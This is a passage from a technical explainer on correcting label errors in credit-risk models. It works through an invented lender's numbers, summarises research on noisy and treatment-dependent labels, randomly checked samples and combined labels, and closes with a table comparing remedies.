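The correction formula also holds when the error rates a and b vary with the features, but a lender with dozens of features can't check enough loans to estimate both rates for every kind of borrower.

A decision with a 50% cut-off doesn't require knowing the label's error rate, provided that the rate is the same for failures and good payers with the same features. If f(x) is the error rate for features x, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows that a true cut-off of t corresponds to a recorded cut-off of t + f(x) × (1 − 2t), which leaves a 50% cut-off unchanged. A true cut-off of 10% becomes 14% where the label is wrong 5% of the time, and 22% where it is wrong 15% of the time. Lenders rarely use a cut-off near 50%, so they can't expect much help from this result.

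The paper also proves that the recorded labels preserve the ranking if the error rates depend on the features only through a score that orders borrowers by true risk, both error rates are highest where the outcome is most uncertain, and b − a doesn't rise as the risk rises. People labeling images might meet these conditions, since they make more mistakes on borderline cases. The invented lender doesn't meet them, because its label misses 40% of failures in band A but only 20% in the riskier band B. The label still ranks the two bands correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

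If label errors can depend on both the features and the true outcome, more data won't solve the problem. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that a prediction error proportional to the amount of label noise can remain however large the sample is. Ordinary training on the recorded labels already achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor. Improving on that guarantee requires correctly labeled cases or strong assumptions.

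Recent work hasn't removed this requirement. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that error rates can't be identified from noisy labels without further assumptions, even when the rates don't depend on the features. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) covers errors that depend on the features, but requires a + b to be below 1 for every kind of case.

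### When past decisions change the errors

Label errors can also depend on how a person was treated, because treatment can change both the true outcome and the label. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an undiagnosed heart attack after doctors don't enroll them in a care program. In the program, the same patient might have avoided the heart attack but been mistakenly diagnosed with one.

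They therefore define a separate true outcome, label and pair of error rates for each decision t:

P(Yₜ=1|x) = (1 − bₜ) × P(Yₜ\*=1|x) + aₜ × (1 − P(Yₜ\*=1|x))

To see whether this matters in practice, they re-analyzed the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their study of the health program. They split both medical cost and the number of chronic conditions into high and low at the 55th percentile, and treated cost as the label and chronic conditions as the target.

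| Patients | Number | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The difference doesn't show up in the overall rates because 99% of the patients were not enrolled. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrollees received closer supervision, which raised their costs even if they weren't especially ill.

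That is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. The program selected people with high predicted costs, who would probably have had more false positives and fewer false negatives even without enrolling. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the groups could explain the result. They also say it probably doesn't affect the original study's main findings about race.

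Their method estimates what would happen if everyone received decision t:

1. Estimate the label's error rates among people who received t.
2. Estimate the probability that each kind of person received t.
3. Train a model on the people who received t, using the corrected loss and a weight for each person.

The weight is similar to the one for rejected applicants:

w(x) = P(T=t) / P(T=t|x)

Suppose the invented lender phoned 60% of band B borrowers and 20% of band A borrowers when they looked likely to miss a payment. To predict risk without calls, it would train on the 68% of borrowers it did not phone. Band B makes up 17.6% of these borrowers. Weighting each band B borrower by 0.68 / 0.40 = 1.7 and each band A borrower by 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85 restores the original shares of 30% for band B and 70% for band A.

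Guerdan and colleagues prove that the weighted, corrected loss has the right average under four assumptions:

- the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision
- the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the person received
- nothing missing from the features influenced both the decision and the outcomes
- every kind of person had some chance of receiving each decision

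The method also needs the error rates. If nobody has checked the labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest using "anchors", facts about true risk that come from outside the data. Suppose some band A borrowers have pledged enough cash to cover their loans, and so have no chance of failing to repay. Their recorded default rate of 1% equals a. If the lender also knows that the band's true failure rate is 5%, it can work out that b is 40%. An anchor can also be the fact that a certain kind of person is sure to have the outcome.

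### How well the combined correction works

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew every outcome under both decisions. They varied the label's errors among people who received no intervention and measured how accurately each model predicted the true outcome without it. These are the accuracies with 60,000 cases:

| Model | a = 0, b = 40% | a = 10%, b = 30% | a = b = 20% | a = 30%, b = 10% | a = 40%, b = 0 |
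|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 46.8% |
| True outcomes, ignores the decision | 61.6% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| Allows for the decision, ignores label error | 51.4% | 68.2% | 75.1% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| Corrects both, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.0% | 66.6% | 68.4% | 64.6% |
| Corrects both, known error rates | 73.7% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
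| True outcomes without the intervention | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 76.9% |

With known error rates, the combined correction came within about five percentage points of a model trained on the true outcomes. It did much worse with estimated rates. In two of the table's five columns, a model that ignored label error did better than the fully corrected one. The uncorrected model did best when the two error rates were equal, as Hand's formula predicts for a cut-off of 50%. Accuracy at that cut-off is a poor measure of calibration, so the table probably understates the value of correction for a lender that sets prices.

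They then added label errors to data from two real experiments. One was a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, with 12,994 people and 58 features. The other was a job training program in which 297 people took part and 2,915 did not. Here they tested how accurately each model estimated the program's average effect. When the error rates were known, the corrected models did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The weights made little difference, perhaps because the networks were flexible enough without them.

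The results depended heavily on the choice of anchors. The method worked well with the known average rate and the assumption that some people had no risk. It did badly with the assumption that some people were certain to have the outcome, because the highest predicted risk in the Oregon data was only about 85%. The same problem is likely in lending, since hardly any applicant is certain to default. A builder couldn't have discovered the mistake from the recorded labels, so the anchors have to come from people who know how the labels arose.

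### Collection calls and loan terms

Lending fits this framework well because a lender's treatment of borrowers affects both repayment and arrears. In the earlier example, 11% of the band B borrowers the lender phoned failed to repay, compared with 21% of the others. Suppose the lender chose at random whom to phone. The calls prompt many good payers to catch up before they are 90 days behind, but they also lead to more loan restructuring, which resets the arrears of some borrowers who later fail to repay.

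| Band B | Phoned | Not phoned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers | 60% | 40% |
| True failure rate | 11% | 21% |
| Failures the label catches | 66% | 91% |
| Good payers wrongly marked | 4% | 20% |
| Recorded default rate | 10.8% | 34.9% |
| Corrected with the whole band's error rates | 1.2% | 35.6% |
| Corrected with the group's own error rates | 11% | 21% |

The calls reduce failures by 10 percentage points, but recorded defaults fall by 24 points. The band's error rates were right for band B as a whole but are wrong for each group within it. If the lender applied them to both groups, it would estimate a 34-point reduction in failures and might spend far too much on calls.

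The four assumptions are hard to satisfy in lending. If staff phone borrowers who sound worried, something missing from the data influences both the call and the outcome. A lender that sets interest rates by formula gives everyone with the same features the same rate, so it has no evidence about how those borrowers would have repaid at another rate. To get that evidence, it would have to vary the rate at random for some of them.

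Some treatments also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient not to recover, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. The paper uses experts' judgments of what would have happened. A lender that seizes a car after two missed payments could likewise ask experienced staff whether the borrower would have caught up, but their answers would be another proxy label.

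### Methods that use checked cases directly

The earlier correction for an overall failure rate used a random checked sample instead of error rates. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) describes a method called DSL, which applies the same idea to individual cases by giving each one a corrected outcome. If the lender uses its recorded label as the starting point, the formula is:

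corrected outcome = Y + (R / π) × (Y\* − Y)

R is 1 for a checked loan and 0 for any other, and π is the probability of checking a loan. If the lender checks 1% of its loans, 1/π is 100. An unchecked loan keeps its recorded label. A checked failure whose recorded label is 0 counts as 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100, and a checked good payer whose recorded label is 1 counts as 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99.

The corrected outcomes have the right average, even though some of them are extreme. In band A, the lender should find about 14 missed failures and 7 good payers wrongly marked as failures in its checks. The corrected outcomes then add up to 2,765 + 1,400 − 700 = 3,465, which is 4.95% of the band's 70,000 loans. The lender can also fit a model to the corrected outcomes by least squares, although the extreme values make the estimates noisy.

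This improves on correcting with error rates. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that such methods need no assumptions about the errors if the researcher knows each case's probability of being checked. In that case, the methods work even if the errors differ between bands, between borrowers the lender phoned and those it didn't, or in ways nobody has thought of.

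The checks have to follow a known random design. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) points out that an earlier correction for treatment effects, which relies on estimated error rates, is suitable only if the checked cases are a simple random sample, which they are not in the health records that paper deals with.

*Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) addresses a similar problem in a trial of a program for parents. Clinicians reported whether they had delivered the program. Parents' survey answers were a better measure, but parents who received the program may have been more willing to respond. The method models the relation between the two reports and lets it vary with the treatment and the features. It worked acceptably in simulations, but it depends on specifying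 that relation correctly. Checking a random sample of the clinicians' reports would remove the need to specify it.

### Changing or combining labels

If the lender knows why its label is wrong, it can often remove some of the errors at their source. Suppose it extends the outcome window from 12 to 15 months, stops restructured loans from resetting arrears, ignores small or disputed sums, and counts borrowers who catch up as good payers. Assume too that everyone who is going to catch up has done so by month 15. The only remaining errors are the people who stop paying after month 12:

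| | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded default rate, old label | 3.95% | 20.5% |
| Recorded default rate, new label | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Failures the new label misses | 30% | 12.2% |
| Corrected failure rate | 5% | 15% |

The new label's rate in band A is slightly further from the true rate than the old label's, because it no longer has false defaults to offset the failures it misses. But it is much easier to correct, because the lender only has to divide by the share of failures caught. With 700 checked loans in band A, changing the label reduces the standard error of the corrected rate from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.6. It is usually better to change the label first and then correct the errors that remain.

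A lender without the raw data to relabel its old loans has to wait for new loans, and its records will contain two different labels under the same name. A bank that must use the legal definition of default to calculate its capital can keep that label and store another for pricing.

Combining several labels helps if their errors differ. Suppose the lender counts a band A loan as a default if either the 90-day arrears label or the 24-month write-off label marks it. The first catches 60% of failures and the second 70%. If their errors are unrelated, the combined label catches 88%. If the write-off label already catches every failure that the arrears label catches, the combined label catches only 70%. The lender should expect some overlap in the errors, because both labels miss people who stop paying in month 30.

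With enough labels, a lender can sometimes estimate their error rates without any checked cases. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies sum to one, so seven of them are independent. If the labels' errors are unrelated among failures and among good payers, there are also seven unknowns: the true failure rate and two error rates for each label. Two labels give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Three labels based on the same arrears count would not be enough either, because their errors would be closely related. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* also uses several imperfect measurements in place of checked ones.

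### What a correction cannot do for individuals

A correction can give the right failure rate for a group without showing which labels are wrong. In band B, 2,550 of the 6,150 recorded defaulters will repay, but the error rates don't show which ones. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "lottery of mistakes", because a model can do well on average while nobody knows which people it gets wrong.

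The method uses the error rates to generate many plausible sets of true labels, trains a model on each, and flags the people for whom mistakes are most likely. The lender could then check those people's files or have a person decide. These precautions matter most when the lender acts on a person's own label, for example by refusing a former customer because of an old default, and less when it sets a price for a large group from a corrected failure rate.

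### Which remedy to use

The table sets out the main remedies. The examples of harm come from the invented lender, except where the table names a study.

| Remedy | When it fits | Evidence needed | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight past cases | The mix of applicants has changed, but risk within each group has not | The old and new mix, outcomes for every kind of applicant, and stable failure rates within groups | With a flawed label, the weights can enlarge the bias. When band B grew to half of applicants, the weighted rate was 12.2% and the true rate was 10% |
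| Recalibrate with one constant | Everyone's odds of failure have changed by about the same factor | Recent outcomes, with calibration checked in each group | If a recession hurts only band B, the model charges band A too much and band B too little, while the average looks right |
| Retrain on recent loans | The relation between features and true risk has changed | Enough recent outcomes, and evidence from losses or a second label that the error process is stable | If payment holidays have hidden defaults, the allowance for losses on a band A loan falls to €61.25 when it should be €125 |
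| Correct for label error | The label is informative and its errors are stable | Recent error rates for each group and each treatment, or a random checked sample | Pooled error rates give failure rates of 0.7% and 25.1% instead of 5% and 15% |
| Replace the label | A better measure exists, or the raw data allow a better definition | Both labels compared with the target on the same loans | The new label may be easier to predict but less relevant. Kelly's most predictable definition in the earlier table reclassified 38% of the original bad accounts as good |
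| Combine several labels | The labels have different sources of error | A checked sample, or at least three labels with unrelated errors | If the labels share a mistake, their agreement makes the lender too confident |
| Limit the model's use | Nobody can measure the gap, or it is too large for the decision | A list of the decisions that depend on the label, and checks showing which ones the model still supports | An unnecessary limit adds manual work and may deny loans to good payers. A limit that is too weak leaves the lender mispricing loans or refusing people who would repay |
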